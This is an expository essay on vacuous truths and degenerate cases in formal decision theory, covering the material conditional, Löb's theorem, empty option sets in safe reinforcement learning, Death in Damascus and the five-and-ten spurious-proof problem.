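# Vacuous truth and degenerate cases in formal theories of agency

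## What makes a statement vacuously true, and why it matters to a theory of choice

A statement of the form "if A then B", or "every A is B", is vacuously true when it is true only because nothing satisfies A. Someone who owns no cars can truthfully claim that all their cars are electric. Vacuous truths are one kind of degenerate case, in which a definition still literally applies but is no longer informative, as with the largest number on an empty list.

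Vacuous truths cause little trouble in mathematics, but they cause more in formal theories of agency, which are mathematical accounts of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose. These theories compare options by what would follow from each one. The agent takes only one option, so "if I did this" is a false condition for all the others, and a theory that doesn't handle false conditions carefully can assign any consequence to an option the agent doesn't take. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes a $5 bill over a $10 bill because of a valid proof.

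### The material conditional

In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, "if A then B" is the material conditional, written A → B. Its truth depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true.

| A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The conditional A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. It is equivalent to "either A is false or B is true", so when A is false, the conditional is true whether or not B is. "If Paris is in Peru, then 7 is even" and "if Paris is in Peru, then 7 is odd" are therefore both true. They do not contradict each other, because together they are equivalent to "Paris is not in Peru".

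A simple example supports counting an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, though this may look perverse. Everyone accepts that for every whole number x, if x is greater than 5, then x is greater than 3. When x is 6, both halves are true. When x is 4, only the second half is true, and when x is 2, both are false. The general claim covers every number, so the "if" statement must be true in all three cases. It would be false only if the first half were true and the second false, which would be a counterexample. A stricter "if" would force mathematicians to write exceptions into a great many theorems.

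Outside mathematics, the material conditional is a poor match for the ordinary "if". Most speakers reject "if 8 is odd, then 3 is prime", which the truth table makes true. The match is worst for counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would have happened had things gone differently. If nobody ever drops a certain glass, the material reading makes both "if someone drops it, it breaks" and "if someone drops it, it floats to the ceiling" true. Deliberation relies on counterfactuals, and philosophers have mostly abandoned the material reading for them. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, which gives the right answer about the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that even Stalnaker's conditional counts as true when its antecedent, the "if" part,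 holds in no possible world.

### "All" with nothing to be about

"Every phone in this room is off" means that the room contains no counterexample, that is, no phone that is on, so the statement is true in a room without phones. "Every phone in this room is on" is also true there, and the two statements can both be true only if the room has no phones. "Some phone in this room is off" is false in such a room, because "some" needs an instance. Aristotle's logic took "all As are B" to imply that there are As, an implication that modern logic dropped.

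Logicians count a statement about every member of an empty set as true for practical reasons. If every phone in the hall is off and every phone in the kitchen is off, then every phone in the hall or the kitchen is off. The reverse inference also holds, so if every phone in the two rooms is off, then every phone in each room is off. This inference would fail for a kitchen without phones if "every phone in the kitchen is off" were false there. Proofs by induction, which establish a claim for the smallest case and then extend it from each case to the next, often begin with a case that is vacuously true. Programming languages use the same convention. For example, Python's test for whether every item on a list is true returns True for the empty list.

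The convention can still mislead. If a plate held no vegetables, a child who says "I ate every vegetable on the plate" tells the truth but leaves the parent with a false belief. Engineers who check designs against specifications call their version of this problem antecedent failure. For example, a machine that never receives a request satisfies "every request gets an answer".

### The principle of explosion

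In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If A and not-A are both true, then "A or B" follows from A, where B is any statement. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. Mathematicians use each of these steps every day, and a logic that blocks the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. Relevance logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusion, do so.

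Explosion also makes inconsistency easy to recognise. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives three ways of stating that a system is consistent: it never proves both a sentence and its negation, it does not prove a fixed absurdity, or there is at least one sentence it does not prove. The three are equivalent in classical logic. The equivalence of the third depends on explosion, since a system that proves one contradiction proves every sentence.

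Explosion, the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, lets a reasoner prove vacuously true conditionals. A reasoner who has proved not-A and then supposes A has a contradiction, so any B follows under that supposition, and the reasoner may conclude A → B. Anyone who can refute A can therefore prove both "if A, then the payoff is zero" and "if A, then the payoff is a million".

### The usual form of a theory of choice

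Theories of choice mostly share one form: list the options, attach a value to each, take an option with the largest value. The value is usually an expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's lights, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the traditional method, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays it out, one draws up a table of acts, states of the world and outcomes, and weights each outcome by the probability of its state. That works when the states are independent of the acts. Where they are not, the weights must vary with the act:

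EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and the effort of studying at −1. The probability of passing is 0.9 if the student studies and 0.4 otherwise. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the student should study. If the calculation used the same probability of passing for both acts, it would favor not studying, because studying lowers the value by 1 whether the student passes or fails.

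Much of the disagreement between theories is about the small "if" in P(S if A).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act A using the ordinary conditional probability of each state given that the agent does A. It recommends the act that would be the best news about the world.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about, so in one common version P(S if A) is the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A. CDT disagrees with evidential decision theory (EDT) when two people who think alike face the same choice in separate rooms. EDT counts in favour of cooperating that one person's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates. CDT ignores this evidence because neither person's cooperation causes the other's.

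In updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, an agent chooses a policy that specifies what it will do for each observation it might make. It evaluates policies using its prior, which is its beliefs before any observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with EDT and CDT, in which the agent chooses the best current action using its beliefs after observing.

The weights have to exist on any reading. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran calls them "action probabilities" and points out that decision theory needs one for each state given each act available to the agent. The form may have nothing to apply to in three places.

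The list of options may be empty, perhaps because a rule has excluded every candidate. An empty list has no best option, so "take the best" selects nothing, while "every remaining option is safe" is vacuously true.

A material conditional is vacuously true when its "if" clause is false. If a theory values options through material conditionals such as "if I take A, I get u", then for any option the agent does not take, the conditional is true for every u. This starts to matter only once the agent can prove that it will not take a particular option.

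Or the condition may have probability zero, and then a theory built on conditional probability must divide by it.

### The ratio formula and where it is silent

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B also holds:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) > 0

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a fair die, which lands on an odd number with probability 1/2 and on 1 with probability 1/6. The probability that it landed on 1, given that it landed on an odd number, is therefore 1/3.

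If P(A) is zero, P(A and B) is also zero, so the ratio that defines P(B|A) is 0/0, which is undefined. Multiplying both sides by P(A) does not help, because every number satisfies P(B|A) × 0 = 0. An EDT agent that is certain it will not do A therefore has no value for A to compare with the values of its other options. The material conditional fails differently, because when A is false, "if A, then B" is true for every B, which gives A too many consequences.

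Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem and argues that the ratio formula often leaves conditional probabilities undefined when they should have values. Someone who learns that a die landed odd gives probability zero to its having landed even. Surely the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is still 1, but the formula leaves it undefined. Some philosophers reply that a rational agent never gives probability zero to anything possible, so the case cannot arise. Hájek answers that this would make the standard way of learning irrational, because an agent who becomes certain of some evidence gives probability zero to whatever the evidence excludes. This matters for choice because an agent that becomes certain of what it is about to do has given probability zero to everything else it could have done. Mathematicians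 have proposed several repairs, some of which take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio.

### Peano Arithmetic, provability and Löb's theorem

Some theories describe the agent as a program that searches for proofs about its own output, usually in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, so "this formula has a proof" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can express. Programs can be coded too, and when a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does.

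□A means that A has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). Since □A is itself a sentence of arithmetic, PA can prove things about what PA can prove. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as "0 is not equal to 0", so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Soundness is the stronger property that whatever PA proves is true, or □A → A for every sentence A. A reply to the post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* distinguishes consistency from soundness and adds that first-order logic, the logic of PA, cannot quantify over sentences. PA can therefore express its soundness only as a separate statement □A → A for each sentence A.

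PA is sound, so one might expect it to prove □A → A for any A. In 1955 Martin Löb, answering a question that Leon Henkin had raised three years earlier, showed that it hardly ever does. In words, his theorem is that if PA proves "if A is provable, then A", then PA proves A. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

PA therefore proves □A → A only when it already proves A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case.

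*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the intuition behind the theorem with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true ...". Suppose that S is true. Then both the conditional and its "if" part hold, so Santa exists. This argument shows that if S is true, then Santa exists, which is all that S claims. So S is true without the supposition, and therefore Santa exists.

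PA cannot express "true", which protects it from Curry's paradox, but it can express "provable". Löb's proof uses a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". Suppose S is provable. PA can verify proofs, so it is also provable that S is provable, and together these imply that A is provable. The theorem's hypothesis, □A → A, then gives A itself. PA has thus proved "if S is provable, then A". This is equivalent to S, so S is provable, and A follows.

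Setting A to ⊥ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. A consistent PA therefore cannot refute □⊥. Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a system that is consistent but unsound, because □⊥ is false.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. Each program does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable. But let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves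 from FairBot's code that if A is provable, then A is true. This has the form □A → A, so by Löb's theorem A is provable, and the copies cooperate. More generally, if PA can prove that finding a proof of a statement would lead an agent to make it true, then PA proves the statement. This mechanism lets the copies of FairBot cooperate, but it also causes the five-and-ten problem, where an unwelcome statement takes the place of A.

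### False, impossible, provably false, and of probability zero

A material conditional is vacuously true whenever its antecedent is false, even if the antecedent could have been true. For example, if a die lands on 2, any material conditional that begins "If it landed on 6" is vacuously true.

"There is a largest prime number" is impossible, meaning it is true in no possible world. Stalnaker's conditional is vacuous only when its antecedent is impossible, and it handles the die example without trouble.

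Whether a statement is provably false depends on the formal system. Peano arithmetic (PA) refutes "2 + 2 = 5" but not □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction, even though □⊥ is also false and, as a claim about numbers, could not have been true. An agent that acts on proofs runs into vacuous conditionals when its own system refutes their conditions.

Whether a statement has probability zero depends on how probabilities are assigned, and the ratio formula for conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Events with probability zero can still happen. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. That sequence has probability zero, but as Hájek observes, so does every other infinite sequence of tosses, and one of them has to happen. An impossible statement can also be given a probability above zero. Someone who has not worked out whether a large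 number is prime may reasonably give even odds to the statement that it is, even if that statement could not be true.

For a person choosing lunch, "I order the soup" may be false but still possible, whereas the sentence "this program outputs *take the $10*" is a matter of arithmetic if the program is deterministic and its input is fixed. If the program halts with another output, the sentence is impossible in the same sense as the existence of a largest prime, and a proof in Peano arithmetic can refute it by tracing the computation. If the program also assigns probability one to its actual output, it assigns the sentence probability zero.

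## When no option satisfies the rule

"Take the best permitted option" can fail to select anything for three reasons. There may be no options, as when a chess player in stalemate has no legal moves. There may be options but no permitted ones, as when every flight home costs more than the traveller can spend. Or there may be permitted options but no best one, as when someone may name any whole number and receive that many dollars, since a larger number always pays more.

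In chess, the game is a draw by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. A decision rule that doesn't specify what to do when no option satisfies it leaves that choice to whoever programs it.

### What an optimiser does with an empty list

The supremum of a set of numbers, written sup, is its least upper bound, meaning the smallest number that no member exceeds. The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound. For a finite list they are just the largest and smallest entries. Every number is vacuously an upper bound of the empty set ∅, because the set has no member that could exceed it. The least upper bound therefore has to lie below every number, and by the same reasoning the greatest lower bound lies above every number:

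sup ∅ = −∞ and inf ∅ = +∞

The best value on two lists together is the larger of their two best values. This stays true when one list is empty only if the best value of an empty list is defined as −∞. A planner that uses this convention will avoid any path that leads to a state where it has no moves, which is usually sensible.

The convention that inf ∅ = +∞ makes less sense for an agent that values each action by its worst possible outcome. If the agent's model lists no outcomes for some action, perhaps because nobody entered the data, then it is vacuously true that every outcome of that action is excellent. The action's worst-case value is therefore +∞, and the agent prefers it to everything else.

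The convention also supplies only a value, but a program usually has to output an option. Python's function for finding the largest item on a list stops with an error if the list is empty, unless it has been given a default. Other failures are easier to miss. Programmers often block forbidden actions by setting their scores to −∞. If every action is blocked, all the scores tie, and the argmax function in the numerical library NumPy returns the position of the first action, which is forbidden. A program that picks at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each score, gets 0/0, which is undefined.

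### A limit that every action breaks

Suppose a controller has the rule "take the best action with a failure risk below 1%", and these are its actions:

| Action | Value if it works | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% |
| B | 20 | 3% |
| C | 30 | 5% |

No action meets the limit, so "every permitted action is safe" and "every permitted action is certain to fail" are both true of this controller. An inspector who checks only the first statement will approve it. Because the rule selects nothing, the default determines what happens next. If the program drops the limit and maximises value, it takes C, the riskiest action on the list, even though the limit was meant for safety. If it minimises risk, it takes A. If it does nothing, the result depends on the machine, since a lawnmower can stop but an aircraft on its final approach can't. If the designer could have estimated the risk of doing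 nothing, it should have been listed as a fourth action. Agents that act on proofs also need a default for when their search finds no proof.

### Everything obligatory, nothing permitted

An empty set of options has a counterpart in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the simplest account, which the textbook *Logic 2* sets out, an ideal world is one where everything conforms to the norms. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all ideal worlds and permitted if it is true in at least one. If there are no ideal worlds, every statement vacuously meets the first condition and no statement meets the second, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted.

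An older formulation, going back to Leibniz, makes the link to empty conditionals clearer. Let d stand for "all normative demands are met". Then "A is obligatory" means "necessarily, if d then A". When the demands cannot all be met, d is impossible, so the conditional holds for every A.

Standard deontic logic rules this out with an axiom called D, where O stands for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that":

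O A → P A

Under axiom D of deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is permitted. Since "permitted" means "not obligatory not to", the axiom rules out conflicting obligations. In possible-worlds semantics, it corresponds to seriality, the condition that for every world, at least one world is acceptable relative to it.

Seriality is hard to guarantee. Suppose that robbers have injured Smith, and Jones can help. Nobody robs anyone in an ideal world, so none of the worlds that Jones can still bring about is ideal. On the simple account, everything is then obligatory, so Jones must both help Smith and walk past. *Logic 2* avoids this by basing obligations on the best worlds still open to Jones, whether or not they are ideal. He helps Smith in all of those. This solution requires that there be a best world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the Limit Assumption.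 If the open worlds get better and better without end, none is best, and everything is obligatory again.

The main objection to D is that people seem to have conflicting obligations. Someone promises one friend to meet Jones this afternoon and promises another friend not to. D makes this description inconsistent. Dropping D doesn't help much, because the rest of the standard logic combines the two obligations into one, to meet Jones and not meet him. Anything follows from a contradiction, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. The two promises would therefore make everything obligatory, including killing the Prime Minister, which is the example in *Logic 2*.

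One reply distinguishes obligations that other considerations can override from obligations all things considered, and applies D only to the latter. A parent whose child is choking is no longer bound by a lunch appointment. This reply is less helpful for the clashing promises, since neither obviously outweighs the other. Another reply weakens the logic by dropping one of three principles: that obligations can be combined, that the consequences of an obligation are also obligatory, or that a contradiction entails everything (the principle of explosion). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, dropping any of the three also blocks good inferences. Suppose the person with the clashing promises also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if the visit takes place. It no longer follows that they ought to give Tom the letter, though Tom has nothing to do with the conflict.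 Some newer logics suspend the standard principles only for the obligations that clash.

### Infinite menus

A finite menu of options with numerical values always has a best option, possibly tied, but an infinite menu may have none. If option n pays 1 − 1/n dollars, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the supremum of the payoffs is 1 dollar, but no option pays that much. Each option pays less than the next, so a rule that forbids any option when a better one is available forbids them all.

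The usual fix is to accept any option within some small distance of the supremum. With a tolerance of one cent, every option from n = 100 onward qualifies. But somebody has to choose the tolerance, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one cent to half a cent. The fix also fails when the payoffs have no upper bound. If option n pays n dollars, the supremum is +∞ and every option falls infinitely short of it.

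A choice about when to act can have no best option. In an example from John Pollock, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day, forever. On any day, it is better to wait. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

### Death in Damascus

Even with only two options, both can fail the rule if choosing either one is evidence against it. A man in Damascus has learned that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death predicts people well and is already waiting where he expects the man to be. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the story in 1978 as a problem for causal decision theory (CDT).

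Let dying be worth −10 and surviving 0, and suppose that Death predicts correctly nine times in ten. Once the man has settled on Aleppo, he gives probability 0.9 to Death's being there. His journey does not cause Death to move, so CDT uses the same probability for both acts:

EU(Aleppo) = 0.9 × (−10) = −9

EU(Damascus) = 0.1 × (−10) = −1

So he should stay. But once he decides to stay, the two figures swap, and leaving becomes the better act. Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act is still best given that one has chosen it. Neither act here is ratifiable, so neither satisfies the rule "choose a ratifiable act."

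Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids the loop because it values each act assuming the man does it. Both acts are worth −9, and according to the article *death in damascus*, an EDT agent picks the more comfortable place to die. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) first asks how Death decides whom to warn.

Defenders of CDT often reply that the man should toss a coin. If Death cannot predict the coin, a man who has decided to toss it thinks that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying, travelling and tossing are then all worth −5, so nothing beats the toss and it is ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory compares this mixed act to the game of Matching Pennies, where two players who predict each other well can each do no better than flip their coin.

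A version of this reply does not use a coin. James Joyce and others hold that deliberation should end in a balanced state of belief about what one will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives an example in which this balance occurs at a probability of 50.05% for Damascus. The figure fits a man who values survival at $1,000 and for whom leaving costs $1. If p is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − p) and leaving is worth 1,000 × p − 1, and the two are equal when p = 0.5005.

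*Death in Damascus* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Joyce that this man will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $11 if he survives. He calculates that the ticket is worth about $5.50, but it is worth nothing against a Death who never errs, and he knows that he will not escape. His estimate of each act is therefore not believable, even though the balance makes the two acts equally good.

The coin works only if Death cannot foresee it. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers a case where Death foresees how any indecision will turn out, so an undecided man is certain to die. But the man still doesn't know which city Death is in, so firmly choosing either one seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, which makes indecision unstable too. In a variant, Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but correctly predicts firm choices only 60% of the time. A firm choice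 of either city then gives a 40% chance of survival and indecision gives none, so it seems clear that the man should just pick a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that an equilibrium always exists mathematically. If indecision counts as a third option, the equilibrium gives it probability zero and each city one half. But that state is hard to tell apart from indecision, so the theory would both require the man to be undecided and forbid it. The reader concluded that indecision should not be an option. Schwarz agreed, but replied that a theory that recommends indecision must still take its disadvantages into account.

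Schwarz lists four possible responses when no equilibrium exists: every act is irrational, the theory gives no verdict, it is indeterminate which acts are rational, or a backup rule applies. He is unsure which is right, but he wants decision theory to work as an instruction for building an ideal agent, and such an instruction should cover every case. By that standard, a backup rule seems to be the only usable response.

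It would be a mistake to bring in the backup rule only when the set of ratifiable acts is empty, because the one ratifiable act may be terrible. In another of Schwarz's cases, the god Dionysos has predicted where a man will go, and the payoffs are these:

| Act | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

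Someone who chooses Aleppo would have done slightly better in Damascus, and vice versa, so neither choice is ratifiable. Someone who chooses Homs expects −20 and would have had −25 elsewhere, so Homs is ratifiable. Under a rule that requires ratifiability, the man must therefore choose Homs and lose 20, although he could have lost only 1.

Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing degrees of ratifiability. With two options, the degree for A is the value of A minus the value of B, both calculated supposing one chooses A. This always gives a number, so a finite menu always has a winner. Schwarz's reader applied a similar comparison to Dionysos. Choosing Homs looks 5 better than the alternatives, while choosing Aleppo or Damascus looks 9 better than Homs, so the man should avoid Homs. But if the payoff of −25 is changed to −30, Homs looks 10 better and wins, even though the man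 would still lose 20 by choosing Homs and only 1 by choosing either of the other cities. The reader accepted this result, but most people would probably count it against the rule.

### What the guards cost

Engineers who build agents with safety limits regularly face situations where no option meets the limits, and the simplest response is to assume that this doesn't happen. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at least one policy keeps the risk within the limit. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) relies on the stronger Slater condition, under which some policy meets every limit with some margin. Such assumptions are reasonable in a proof, but a theorem that begins "if a safe policy exists" is vacuously true of a machine that has none, and gives its owner no protection. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement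 Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that starts from a policy known to obey the constraints and makes only changes that preserve this. The set of acceptable policies then can't be empty, but someone has to find the first policy, and the final policy depends on it.

Another safeguard is to check whether any option satisfies the rule. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study filters that adjust a machine's commands as little as possible while keeping it safe. They give an exact test of whether any command within the machine's limits meets the safety condition. Their procedure can report "feasible", "infeasible" or, when rounding errors leave the answer open, "unresolved". The test covers one linear safety condition at one moment, but a state that is safe now may not stay safe. For example,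 a car travelling at full speed ten metres from a wall has not crashed but may be unable to stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates states that are safe now from states that stay safe under the agent's policy. An "infeasible" result also leaves open what the machine should do.

A rule needs a fallback to select an action when no option satisfies it. A safety shield, for example, is a program that blocks a learning agent's action when it calculates that the risk is too high. The shield that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows every action whose risk over the next several steps is within a limit. If there are none, it allows every action whose risk is within a set margin of the safest one. If actions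 A, B and C have risks of 2%, 3% and 5%, all above the limit, a margin of one percentage point lets the agent take A or B.

The fallback guarantees that the agent has an action to take, but no longer guarantees that the action's risk is within the limit. The shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up. An agent that takes a 2% risk fifty times has about a 64% chance of failing at least once. When no action satisfies the rule, the reason may be a lack of data more than actual danger. If the data put an action's risk somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield that assumes the worst blocks the action, and the agent may never collect the data that would show the risk is below the limit.

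A relative limit avoids the empty case because it compares each action with the safest one available, so it always allows that one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.6, in a state where the safest action avoids disaster with probability 0.75. An absolute limit allows actions that avoid disaster with probability at least 0.6, while a relative limit lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The drawback is that a relative limit allows riskier actions, especially when even the safest action is dangerous. If the safest action avoids disaster only 10% of the time, the relative limit allows one that avoids it 6% of the time.

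The remaining approach replaces the hard limit with a penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) whose expected cost C(π) is at most d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to solve

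max over π of the min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. If a policy breaks the limit, a larger λ always lowers the expression, so the minimum is −∞. If every policy breaks it, they all tie at −∞, which is sup ∅ again. In training, λ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit, so in this case it keeps growing until the reward has little effect. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, argue that safety constraints on robots are sometimes infeasible in this way and can make training unstable. Their method steers the robot toward the solution of the closest feasible problem. This seems better than letting the penalty keep growing, but the robot then satisfies a different constraint from the one its designers wrote.

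Limits that are barely feasible also require more training. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu and Li (2026) prove that their algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy with no violations, but the number of training episodes in their bound grows as 1/ζ², where ζ measures the size of the feasible region. Halving ζ therefore quadruples the bound. If small violations are acceptable, the bound does not depend on ζ.

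Safety filters use a similar penalty on slack, the amount by which a command falls short of the safety condition. Suppose the preferred force is 0 and safety requires at least 1. With slack s the force is 1 − s, and the filter minimises (1 − s)² + ws², where w is the penalty weight. The minimum is at s = 1/(1 + w), which is 0.1 for a weight of 9 and 0.01 for a weight of 99, and is never zero, even though a force of 1 was available. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), positive slack therefore doesn't show that the hard limit was impossible to meet, and the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero.

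## The five-and-ten problem: how an agent can prove that the better option is worse

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and everything else about the situation. It should take the $10, but some agents that decide by searching for proofs take the $5, because they find a valid proof that if they take the $10, they get nothing.

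Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the problem with two short programs. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks:

```
universe:
    if the agent returns 10: return 10
    if the agent returns 5: return 5

agent:
    for a long time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns x, and
         if the agent returns 10, the universe returns y"
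        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Each program refers to the other, and the agent's program also refers to itself. Quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text, makes this possible.

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better.

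### The derivation

Write A for the number the agent returns and U for the number the universe returns. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0":

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

As before, □P means that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □P → A = 5. If P has a proof, the agent's search finds one. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
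2. A = 5 → U = 5. This comes straight from the universe's program.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). If the agent returns 5, it does not return 10, so the conditional in brackets has a false "if" part and is true.
4. A = 5 → P. Lines 2 and 3 supply the two halves of P.
5. □P → P. This combines lines 1 and 4.
6. P. Löb's theorem turns a proof of □P → P into a proof of P.

Since P has a proof, the agent's search finds one, and the agent takes the $5.

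Line 3 is vacuously true. No part of the universe's program assigns a utility of 0 to taking the $10 bill, and line 3 would still be true if the 0 were a million.

Every step is valid. Lines 1 and 2 describe what the two programs do, lines 3 to 5 use ordinary logic, and line 6 is a theorem. P is also true, because the agent takes the $5. PA can also prove the sensible sentence, in which the $10 bill pays 10, directly from the universe's program. The two sentences are consistent, and together they correctly imply that the agent does not take the $10. The agent may well find the proof of the sensible sentence first, but that proof has x = 5 and y = 10, so it does not affect what the agent does.

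The mistake is in the decision rule. The agent uses "A = 10 → U = 0" as if it described what would happen if the agent took the $10, but the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the more general problem, which can also affect agents that don't rely on proofs. An agent that wrongly gives an action a low value avoids that action, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the value. Thinking longer doesn't help the proof-searching agent either, since its conclusion is already true.

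The post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* shows that the problem has little to do with the money. An agent that takes the $10 gets 10, so P is false if the agent takes the $10 and true if it takes the $5. P is therefore equivalent to "the agent takes the $5", and the agent is in effect following the rule "if I can prove that I will take the $5, take the $5", which wrongly treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it. The post compares this to an agent that kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, that agent kills itself.

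### What the derivation needs

Line 1 describes what the agent does with a proof, so the agent can't prove it without knowing its own code. An agent that treated its own output as an unknown input to the universe could prove line 2 but not line 1.

The derivation also needs Löb's theorem, though not PA in particular. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the conditions the theorem requires. If a system proves a sentence, it must also prove that the sentence is provable. If "A → B" and A are both provable, B must be too. The system must be able to prove that anything provable is provably provable, and it must allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy meet the other conditions and become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added, so switching to another standard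 logic is not an easy way to avoid the problem.

The remaining requirement is that the agent actually finds the proof, and this is where the derivation has drawn the most serious objection.

### Having a proof and finding it

Line 1 goes from "P has a proof" to "the agent finds a proof of P", and the forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the agent cannot justify this step. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two bills. It might find a proof that the $10 is better before it reaches a proof of P, and then it would take the $10. To prove line 1, the agent would have to prove that no proof favoring the $10 comes earlier. The obvious way to do that is to assume that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

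The post also describes an agent that looks only for the proof P. This agent can prove line 1, but the post calls it uninteresting because its designer has in effect built it to take at most $5.

The agent in *Embedded Agency* accepts any proof with x > y and keeps searching if it finds any other proof, so it fits neither description. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x > y, and the $10 if it runs out of time. If it can find a proof of P in time, no other proof can make it take the $10, so line 1 doesn't depend on the consistency of PA.

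The argument still has a gap because the agent's search is finite. Ordinary Löb's theorem shows that a proof of P exists but doesn't limit its length, and a proof too long to find would not affect the agent's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closes this gap with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

Let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters", and let P(k) be the sentence P for an agent that searches all proofs of up to k characters. By the reasoning in lines 1 to 5, PA proves

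□ₖP(k) → P(k), for every k

Critch's theorem then gives a number K such that PA proves P(k) for every k greater than K. (The theorem requires the limit on proof length to grow fast enough as k increases, and a limit of k characters does.)

The proof that covers every k above K has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular agent only requires writing down that agent's k, which takes few symbols in binary. A limit of a million characters, for example, takes twenty binary digits. So when k is large, the proof of P(k) is far shorter than k characters, and the agent finds it.

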